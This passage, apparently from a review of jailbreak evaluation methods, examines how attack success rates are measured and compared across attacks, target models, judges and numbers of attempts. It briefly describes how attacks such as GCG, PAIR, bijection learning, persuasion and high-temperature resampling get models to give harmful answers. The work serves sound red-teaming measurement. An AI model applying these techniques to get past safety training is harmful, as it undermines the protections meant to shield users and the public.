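$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success probabilities near zero, so ASR rises slowly with more attempts. For example, if ASR@100 were 60% and $\alpha$ were 0.4, the share of requests still unbroken would fall from 40% at 100 attempts to about 16% at 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, predictions of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

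A Beta distribution doesn't fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. Fitting these results required adding a separate group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero. Whether such requests are impossible or just very hard has little effect on ASR@100 but a large effect on a forecast for 10,000 attempts.

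The shape of the curve at high numbers of attempts is also disputed. For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that the average of this chance over many requests usually shrinks more slowly, following a power law, because a few requests are very hard. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was an exception. Biroli ran repeated attacks on up to 400 AdvBench requests in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) and argues that there is no clean power law, since the exponent drifts as attempts increase. Biroli excludes GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR from this analysis because their attempts are not independent.

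Biroli also distinguishes the number of prompt variants from the number of responses to each, which a single $k$, as in "ASR@100", leaves unclear. Suppose that for some request, one wording in 20 gets a harmful answer half the time and the others never do. An attacker who tries 100 wordings once each has a 92% chance of success. An attacker who tries 10 wordings ten times each also gets 100 responses, but has only a 40% chance, because all ten wordings may be ones that never work.

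### Setting 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in the 2023 paper by Huang, Gupta and colleagues that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. This attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target model picks its next token. On Llama 2 13B Chat, it collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scorer picked one of them and a judge labelled it, giving an attack success rate of 89%. GCG's rate was 31%, but after running for 500 steps it produced only one response per request, using the final suffix.

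The 58-point gap doesn't support the paper's conclusion that Generation Exploitation was the more effective attack, because even a 1% chance of success per response makes at least one success in 392 responses nearly certain. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 chances too, by trying that many of the suffixes it produced during its 500 steps.

They also checked how much the settings themselves contributed. They collected 49 responses to each of the original 100 requests at every setting, and added settings with higher temperatures, which make a model choose unlikely tokens more often. On the 13B model, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature.

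The two rates diverged because a higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but raised others from practically zero to a small chance. A request whose chance per attempt rises from 0% to 2% becomes 63% likely to succeed at least once in 49 attempts. A request that drops from 60% to 58% per attempt remains nearly certain to succeed at least once.

In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, which gave the jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but the unchanged requests only one. They sent the unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and the ASR reached 83%. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on the same model and most of the others below 60%.

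The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the remaining five-point difference can't be read as the jailbreak's real advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to mostly agree, but did not have the original judge. Text sampled at such a high temperature is also often garbled, and a judge may accept some of it as a successful attack. Some of the requests were also easy. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

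Resampling still appears to have a considerable effect on AdvBench, although the effect could be smaller there because the requests are blunter. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 responses per request, half of the 50 AdvBench requests succeeded according to their stricter judge.

An attack with $k$ attempts therefore needs a baseline with $k$ attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unchanged requests to the same target, with the same settings and number of responses, and also reporting a one-attempt baseline. In a hypothetical example, an attack has an ASR@50 of 85%, while the unchanged requests reach 5% after one attempt and 70% after 50. The new prompts then account for at most 15 of the 80 points gained over the one-attempt baseline. Keeping the results for each request also shows whether the attack succeeded on any requests that resampling did not.

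Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N jailbreaking as a harder baseline. This 2024 method by Hughes and colleagues makes a new random change to the request at each attempt, such as capitalizing random letters. It overtook ADV-LLM in Feng and colleagues' comparison. If a more complex attack can't beat it with the same number of attempts, the extra complexity adds little.

### Repetition multiplies the judge's mistakes

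A judge's false positives add up over repeated attempts, as with PAIR and TAP earlier. At a false positive rate of 2%, with independent errors, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 87% of requests after 100 attempts each. Keeping this figure below 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one error in 2,000 failed responses. The judges tested on labelled jailbreak responses in the last section were far less accurate than that.

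The errors can also hide real differences between targets. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real successes and still has a false positive rate of 2%. One target never gives a harmful answer, while another gives one in every 1,000 responses to each request. Their true ASR@100 is 0% and about 10%, but their measured rates would be 87% and 88%.

In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because a judge's errors are not independent. If a request gets 100 identical refusals, the judge has only one real chance to make an error. It has more chances when the responses vary, as they do when sampled at a high temperature.

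Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that these errors favour attacks that submit many responses to the judge over attacks that submit one. They recommend that researchers read the apparent successes and remove the false ones. This takes less work than labelling a full sample, since ASR@k needs only one confirmed success per request. However, this check doesn't recover successes the judge missed. If the attack stopped at a false success, the researchers also have to resume the search to find out whether a later attempt would have worked.

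### What an attempt costs

Two attacks can have different compute budgets even if they get the same number of target responses. Beyer and colleagues compare GCG and PAIR at common settings, with 500-token responses. Here, a model run is one pass through a model, either to score a candidate prompt or to produce one token.

| Cost per request | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the target | 1 | Up to 60 |
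| Responses from an attacker model | None | Up to 60 |
| Model runs, without judging | 256,000 | Up to 60,000 |
| Gradient computations | 500 | None |

GCG uses far fewer target responses but more model runs. By the same count, the 392 responses of Generation Exploitation would take 196,000 model runs, not far below GCG's total. Even model runs are a rough unit, because one run can take much longer than another depending on text length and model size.

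The constraints that matter depend on the attacker. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays for responses and risks detection, since a company can notice hundreds of similar prompts from one account. For someone running an open model on their own hardware, the main constraint is computing time. Studies have reported queries per success, running time on the same hardware, money, or the number of arithmetic operations. Beyer and colleagues consider all of these useful and recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. If neither matches, one attack is clearly better only if it does better on every measure.

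Researchers can plot success rate against budget instead of choosing a single budget to report. For an attack that stops at its first success, they only need to record how much of the budget each request used before the attack succeeded. The curve then shows the share of requests broken at or below each budget. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG reached substantial success rates with far fewer steps than its default 500, so papers that run it only at the default can make it look as if it needs more compute than it does.

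For independent attempts, a single set of results can supply the whole curve. If $c$ of $m$ attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}.$$

For a request with two successes in ten attempts, the estimator gives 53% for $k=3$. Averaging the result over all requests estimates ASR@3 using all ten attempts per request, not just the first three. Feng and colleagues credit this estimator to Chen and colleagues, who developed it in 2021 for tests of code-writing models. It works only when $k$ is no larger than the number of attempts made.

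Researchers can also use the curve to find how many attempts an attack needs to succeed on a given share of requests. Feng and colleagues found that random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B had succeeded on 95% of the HarmBench requests after 484 attempts each. Their prediction from 200 attempts was 466. The number of attempts needed can still distinguish two attacks whose success rates both end near 100%.

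### Success across an attack's configurations

Most attacks have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the length of the suffix or the instructions for the attacker model. Papers often report only the best result. Maple and colleagues propose publishing the ASR for every configuration tested, along with two summary measures. One is union coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one configuration. The other is the variant sensitivity measure (VSM), which compares the best configuration with the average:

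$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

A VSM of 0 means all configurations did equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one did far better than most.

They tested nine configurations of PAIR, combining its three sets of instructions with one, two or three attempts. They also tested 36 configurations of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a simple code through examples and then sends the request in that code. These configurations differed in how many letters the code left unchanged and how many examples the target saw. All the tests used the same 100 HarmBench requests.

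| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The result for Llama-3.1-8B best supports the proposal. A developer who saw only the 17% might think the model fairly resistant, but an attacker who tried all 36 configurations would succeed on 43 of the 100 requests.

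Both measures depend on which configurations the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 versions of bijection learning never succeeded. Leaving them out would lower the VSM from 0.80 to 0.66, though the attack would be just as dangerous. For PAIR, much of the VSM comes from mixing configurations with different numbers of attempts. With three attempts in every configuration, the VSM falls to about 0.14 on Mistral-7B and 0.11 on Qwen3-0.6B, so the choice of instructions mattered much less than the published values suggest.

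Union coverage can only rise as researchers add configurations, and some of the rise may come from the extra attempts, as with PAIR's three sets of instructions. Running the best version of bijection learning 36 times on each request would show how much of the rise does.

According to Maple and colleagues, the strongest objection is that the best ASR is the right number to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They reply that a real attacker can switch configurations when one fails, so the best single configuration may understate the threat. They also argue that the extra reporting takes little work, since researchers have usually run several configurations before choosing one. Publishing the result for every configuration on every request would go beyond their proposal and be more useful still. Readers could then calculate either measure, or leave out configurations they consider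 irrelevant.

Their evidence covers two attacks on small open models. They left out commercial models because of the cost, so it is unclear how sensitive those models are to an attack's settings.

### Sampling error

An ASR from a limited number of requests would have come out differently with another selection from the same population. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent requests, an approximate 95% interval is

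$$p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

These are the margins for an ASR of 50%, where the interval is widest:

| Requests | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 |
| 100 | ±9.8 |
| 207 | ±6.8 |
| 520 | ±4.3 |

An attack that succeeds on half of Chao and colleagues' 50 requests could thus have a true success rate from about 36% to 64%. The last margin is too narrow for AdvBench, because an attack tends to succeed or fail on near-duplicate requests together. If all the requests in each group of duplicates had the same outcome, AdvBench would be no more informative than Golchin and Wetter's 207 requests, and the margin would be about ±7 percentage points or wider.

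The approximation breaks down near 0% and 100%. For zero successes, it gives a margin of zero, which would mean complete certainty. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses an exact method for such cases and gets an upper limit of 3.6% for no successes on 100 requests. With 50 requests, the limit is 7.1%.

More attempts per request give a better estimate of how the target responds to those requests, but not of how it responds to requests that aren't on the list. Someone who only wants to know how a model does on the 520 AdvBench requests can test them all, which leaves no sampling error from the choice of requests. The result can still vary between runs, because the search and the target's responses usually involve chance. To measure that variation, researchers have to repeat the whole attack, including any training of the attacker model.

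When two attacks are tested on the same requests, the margins of error on their separate success rates are a poor guide to whether one attack is better. Requests that both attacks broke, or that neither broke, don't help to distinguish them. Suppose attack A succeeds on 30 of 50 requests and attack B on 25, with eight requests broken only by A and three only by B. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the ten-point lead is weak evidence that A is better. This calculation requires the result for each request, not just the two percentages.

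## Comparing attack success across methods, models and papers

Published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat range from 1% to 84%, even among studies that use AdvBench and judge one response per request. In the original experiments, a universal suffix succeeded on 84% of held-out requests. The AdvPrompter comparison measured 1.0% for a universal suffix, and Nguyen and colleagues report 34% by keyword matching. The table lists the differences in set-up that these papers document.

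| | Original experiments | AdvPrompter comparison | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84% | 1.0% | 34% |
| Requests tested | 100, held out | 104, held out | 50, without near-duplicates |
| Suffix | Universal, optimised on 25 requests | Universal | Universal or one per request (unclear) |
| Search steps | 500 | Original settings "where applicable" | 250 |
| Prompt template | The model's default | Tailored to each target | Not described |
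| Judge | Reasonable attempt to comply | Keyword matching with a longer list | Keyword matching |
| Runs | One suffix | Average of three | One |

The target model's decoding settings also differed. In the AdvPrompter comparison, the target always generated the most likely next token, while Nguyen's group sampled from Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8.

The 83-point gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of requests, since the margin of error on 100 requests is at most about ten points. Poor generalisation can't explain it either, because universal GCG succeeded on only 0.3% of the training requests in the AdvPrompter comparison, compared with 88% in the original experiments. GCG also did worse in the AdvPrompter comparison when it searched for a separate suffix for each request, succeeding on 23.7% instead of 56%. Vicuna-7B shows a large gap as well as Llama 2, with universal GCG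 succeeding on 98% of requests in the original experiments and 36.7% in the AdvPrompter comparison.

Nobody has isolated the cause. A longer list of refusal phrases can only lower a success rate, but its effect here is unknown. To find the cause, researchers would have to start from one of these set-ups and change one row of the table at a time.

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate. For GCG on Llama 2, Nguyen's group counted 17 successes out of 50 requests with keyword matching, 9 with a judge that follows StrongREJECT's instructions, and 2 with a trained classifier. GCG had only one response per request, so all of this variation comes from the judges.

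### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates meaningfully. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

A hypothetical medical trial illustrates why compared figures must measure comparable quantities. Researchers might claim that a new treatment is better because more patients survive with it than with standard care, when they counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and three for standard care. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

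For a jailbreak, the quantity of interest is the probability that an attack really succeeds. With one response per request, it is

$$\alpha=\Pr_{q\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[s(R,q)=1\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of harmful requests, $q$ is a request drawn from it, and $R$ is the target's response to the adversarial prompt for $q$. The criterion $s$ equals 1 if the response is truly a success. The probability also depends on the attack conditions, such as what the attacker can see and what resources it may use. If there are several responses per request, the rule for combining them is also part of the definition.

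Researchers can't measure $\alpha$ directly, so they use a list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge in place of $s$. The measurement is valid to the extent that the list represents the intended population and the judge applies the intended criterion. The criterion also has to make sense. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every response that contains the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. A program could apply this criterion perfectly, but the result wouldn't measure safety.

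A list of requests can fail this test even with a perfect judge. In the comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, the 160 unchanged requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. Some of these requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so a high success rate on them is not evidence that a model is unsafe. This problem is less common in AdvBench because its requests are worded bluntly.

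The 84% and the 1.0% for GCG nominally measure nearly the same quantity, the chance that one universal suffix gets one successful response on a held-out AdvBench request. But the two papers may have used different prompt templates, which are part of the attack's conditions. The 34% may measure something else, because the search was half as long and each request may have had its own suffix.

The measurements are also doubtful, because the judges in the 2026 study give success rates up to 30 points apart for the same GCG responses on Llama 2, and without independent human labels we can't tell which judge is most accurate. The three figures therefore don't show that GCG became weaker between 2023 and 2026.

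With a warm start, AdvPrompter had an ASR@1 of 12.5% on Llama 2, compared with 1.0% for GCG in the same experiments and 84% for GCG elsewhere. The 1.0% is the better comparison because it comes from the same experiments, but only if that version of GCG worked properly. A group that introduces a new attack should first check that its copy of an older attack can reproduce a published result.

### Eight attacks, three models and three judges

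Nguyen and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by running eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used Chao and colleagues' 50 AdvBench requests for every attack and scored the results with three judges. Each attack's average over the three target models covers 150 cases.

| Attack | Responses per request | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
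|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | Up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | Up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
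| Twenty harmful examples | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first by keyword matching but last by the StrongREJECT-style judge, largely because many replies only repeated the request in English. Persuasion, which rewords the request using five persuasion techniques, ranked seventh by keyword matching and first by the judge.

For attacks with several responses per request, the columns differ in how they handle those responses as well as in the judge. Keyword matching counted a request as a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase. The trained classifier judged one response, which a separate model had picked. The StrongREJECT-style judge scored every response, and the highest score counted. The three attacks with the highest success rates under keyword matching all had at least four responses per request, so part of their lead may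 come from having more chances to succeed.

Attacks with one response avoid this complication, but their ranking still depends on the judge. Among them, DeepInception ties with GCG for the highest success rate by keyword matching and has the highest rate by the StrongREJECT-style judge, but the trained classifier recorded no successes for it.

Persuasion's first place needs a manual check, because the same Qwen3-30B model wrote the persuasive prompts and scored the responses. It gave the maximum score to Vicuna's responses to all 50 requests, including one to develop a video game. That seems too high for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the judge's instructions are to prefer the higher score when in doubt. However, using the same model for the attack and the scoring doesn't always raise the success rate. Qwen3-30B also guided PAIR's search, and PAIR had the third-lowest success rate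 of the eight attacks.

The order of the target models was more stable than the order of the attacks. Averaged over the eight attacks, the success rate was highest on Vicuna and lowest on Llama 2 according to every judge:

| Judge | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 86.8% | 73.5% | 44.8% |
| Trained classifier | 27.5% | 17.8% | 14.8% |
| StrongREJECT-style judge | 47.3% | 23.3% | 10.0% |

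This is reasonable evidence that Vicuna was the easiest of the three to break in this setup. It doesn't show why, because the models differ in design and training, and Qwen3 ran at a lower temperature than the other two.

#### Changing the number of attempts

In the main experiment on Vicuna, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, as scored by the StrongREJECT-style judge. But rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had only one response. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, the ranking reversed, with DeepInception rising to 66% and rewriting falling to 16%.

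The same four results can be arranged differently:

| | One response or search | Five responses or searches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |
| Rewriting | 16% | 64% |

If a complete search counts as one attempt, DeepInception leads by 16 points with one attempt and by only two with five. If each response from the target counts as an attempt, the fairer comparison is 66% against 16%, since both attacks could then use up to five responses. The attacks would still use different amounts of computation, because rewriting also uses the target model to rephrase requests and check for refusals.

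Repetition could account for most of rewriting's original score of 64%. If all requests were equally difficult and each of five independent searches succeeded 16% of the time, at least one search would succeed on about 58% of requests.

#### Asking the same question 100 times

In their test with 100 responses to each unchanged request, Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8. This is the default in Ollama, the program they used, not an unusually high setting chosen to make the model fail. Keyword matching recorded a success for 100% of requests, the trained classifier for 80% and the StrongREJECT-style judge for 50%. With one response per request, all three had recorded 0%.

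In an informal manual review, the share was about 42%. The reviewer used a subjective standard but largely agreed with the StrongREJECT-style judge on the responses the judge had marked as successes. The 50% figure is therefore unlikely to come mainly from judge errors.

By that judge, none of the eight attacks in the main experiment had succeeded on more than 30% of requests to Llama 2. Sending the plain requests 100 times therefore beat all eight. But it also used far more responses than any of them, so the result doesn't show that the attacks are useless.

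The researchers hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They are tentative because sampling many times may also produce more incoherent responses that a judge mistakes for successes.

The study covers three small open models, and the researchers ran the complete experiment only once. They didn't validate the StrongREJECT-style judge against independent labels, and they don't claim statistical significance. Small gaps, such as DeepInception's lead of one case out of 150 over AutoDAN by that judge, therefore mean little. Chance can't explain the 140-case difference between keyword matching and the StrongREJECT-style judge for translation.

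### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardise

Researchers can avoid some of these differences by using a shared framework. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both supply a list of requests and a judge, and both fix how the target generates responses, including their length. JailbreakBench also stores adversarial prompts from earlier attacks so other groups can retest them.

HarmBench found that response length affects the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues report that measured success fell as the target wrote more tokens, and suggest that judges may make different numbers of errors on short and long responses. A short token limit could also cut a response off after an agreeable opening, before the model starts to refuse. Two papers with different limits could therefore report different success rates for the same prompts on the same model.

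Stored prompts remove the variation between searches, so they are useful for checking whether two groups have set up a target model in the same way. They are less useful for measuring how well a new model resists attack, since a new search might find prompts that work better.

A framework makes results comparable only if researchers use all of it. Many take only the requests from HarmBench, and often different numbers of them, so a result reported on HarmBench can be as ambiguous as one reported on AdvBench. Panfilov and colleagues tested 50 HarmBench requests, Maple and colleagues 100, Feng and colleagues 159 and Wu and colleagues 510.

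The attacker's budget can also vary. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR with one stream of three attempts, and its best result on Mistral-7B was 69%. Xu and colleagues report 79.5% for PAIR on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both studies took their requests from HarmBench but used different numbers of them. The two figures alone can't show whether one version of PAIR was better.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

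In one of the larger comparisons within a single study, Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025, using 200 HarmBench requests. They did not test GCG. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4o was the main judge and Llama Guard the second, and people settled cases where the two disagreed. This procedure can't catch an error that both judges make.

Averaged over all 13 attacks, the success rate was lowest on OpenAI's o1-mini, at 16.8%. It was 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The highest average, 61.9%, was on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost as easy to break despite being newer and much larger. (The paper's text gives an average of about 17% for both o1-mini and Claude, but the results in its main table give the higher figure for Claude.)

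The attacks are harder to compare because each was run with the settings from its original paper, so the resources they use differ greatly. The table shows five of the attacks, with resource use measured on Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Average success, ten models | Lowest and highest | Success on Llama-3-8B | Tokens used per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 0% and 91% | 66.0% | 5,682 |
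| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 25% and 79.5% | 68.0% | 81,789 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 0% and 99% | 97.0% | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 28% and 80% | 57.5% | 889 |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 14% and 80% | 37.0% | 74,162 |

LLM-Adaptive tries to make the target start its reply with a word such as "Sure", while CodeAttacker puts the request into a fixed template. LLM-Adaptive succeeded more often than CodeAttacker on Llama-3-8B, but it used about 500 times as many tokens, so the result doesn't show which attack would do better with an equal budget. The comparison with PAIR is clearer because CodeAttacker succeeded more often on the same model with fewer tokens and in less time.

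An average over models can also hide very different patterns. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on at least 91% of requests for six models and at most 5% for the other four. ActorBreaker, which spreads the attack over several turns of conversation, had a similar average but worked to some degree on every model. Xu and colleagues measure this difference with a concentration index:

$$C=w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_N^2.$$

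Here $w_i$ is the attack's success rate on model $i$ divided by the sum of its rates on all $N$ models. With ten models, the index is 0.10 if an attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. ActorBreaker's index is 0.11 and LLM-Adaptive's is 0.16. The index measures only how evenly success is spread, so an attack that works 2% of the time on every model also gets 0.10.

Their measure of stability also needs care. They used each attack to write ten prompts for each of 12 questions and reported how much the outcomes varied. If a share $p$ of the prompts succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is zero if every prompt succeeds or if every prompt fails. DrAttack, another of the 13 attacks, therefore appears quite stable at 0.12, although its average success rate over the ten models was only about 26%.

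ReNeLLM appears the least stable, at 0.44. Its outcomes varied on all 12 questions, so it succeeded at least once on each. If an attacker could make ten attempts per question, its success rate on these questions would be 100%. A developer might therefore worry more about this "unstable" attack than about one that fails consistently.

#### Did the newer models train on the test?

HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so newer models may resist its requests because their developers trained on them. To test this, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench. The models' average attack success rate on it fell by 27.9 points to 32.1%, still higher than the 19.8% average for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They conclude that exposure to the benchmark can improve a model's results but doesn't explain all of the newer models' advantage.

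They also tested the models on new requests that overlap little with HarmBench, and report that attack success on the fine-tuned models fell by 26.1 points. That would mean the training helped almost as much with unfamiliar requests. But all 13 results for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench. This looks like a copying error, so the 26.1-point drop is unreliable.

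Some other results for the same attack, model and benchmark differ between the main comparison and the appendix. CodeAttacker's success rate on Mistral is 73% in one and 48% in the other. The rate for Flip, an attack that disguises a request by reversing parts of its text, is 26.5% in one and 5% in the other on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which may come from separate runs or from mistakes. Either way, a 20-point gap between two individual results in this study is weak evidence of a real difference.

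### Figures from developers

To compare OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-Red with another company's, a reader needs to know the requests or scenarios, the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge's criterion for each. A commercial service can change while keeping the same name, so an outside tester should also record the test date and the type of account used.

### What a paper needs to report

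Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Readers usually can't correct an unfair comparison afterwards unless the researchers saved detailed results. Nguyen and colleagues propose a minimum record for reproducing an experiment. Drawing on both, a paper that wants others to compare its attack success rate with theirs should report:

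- the exact requests, how the researchers chose them, and which ones they used to build or train the attack;
- the target's version, prompt template, system instructions, sampling settings and maximum response length, along with any filters around it;
- what the attacker could see and change, including whether it built its prompts on the target or on another model;
- the attack's settings and stopping rule, and its full cost in target responses, search steps and calls to other models;
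- the success criterion in words, and the judge's version, instructions and threshold;
- the judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample, separately for each target and attack where possible;
- how the paper turns several responses into one result per request;
- the success rate for unchanged requests with the same settings and number of responses;
- how much the result varies when the researchers repeat the whole experiment.

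Researchers should also keep every response and the result for each request, and share them where it is safe. Another group could then rescore the responses with a better judge, even after the target model is no longer available.
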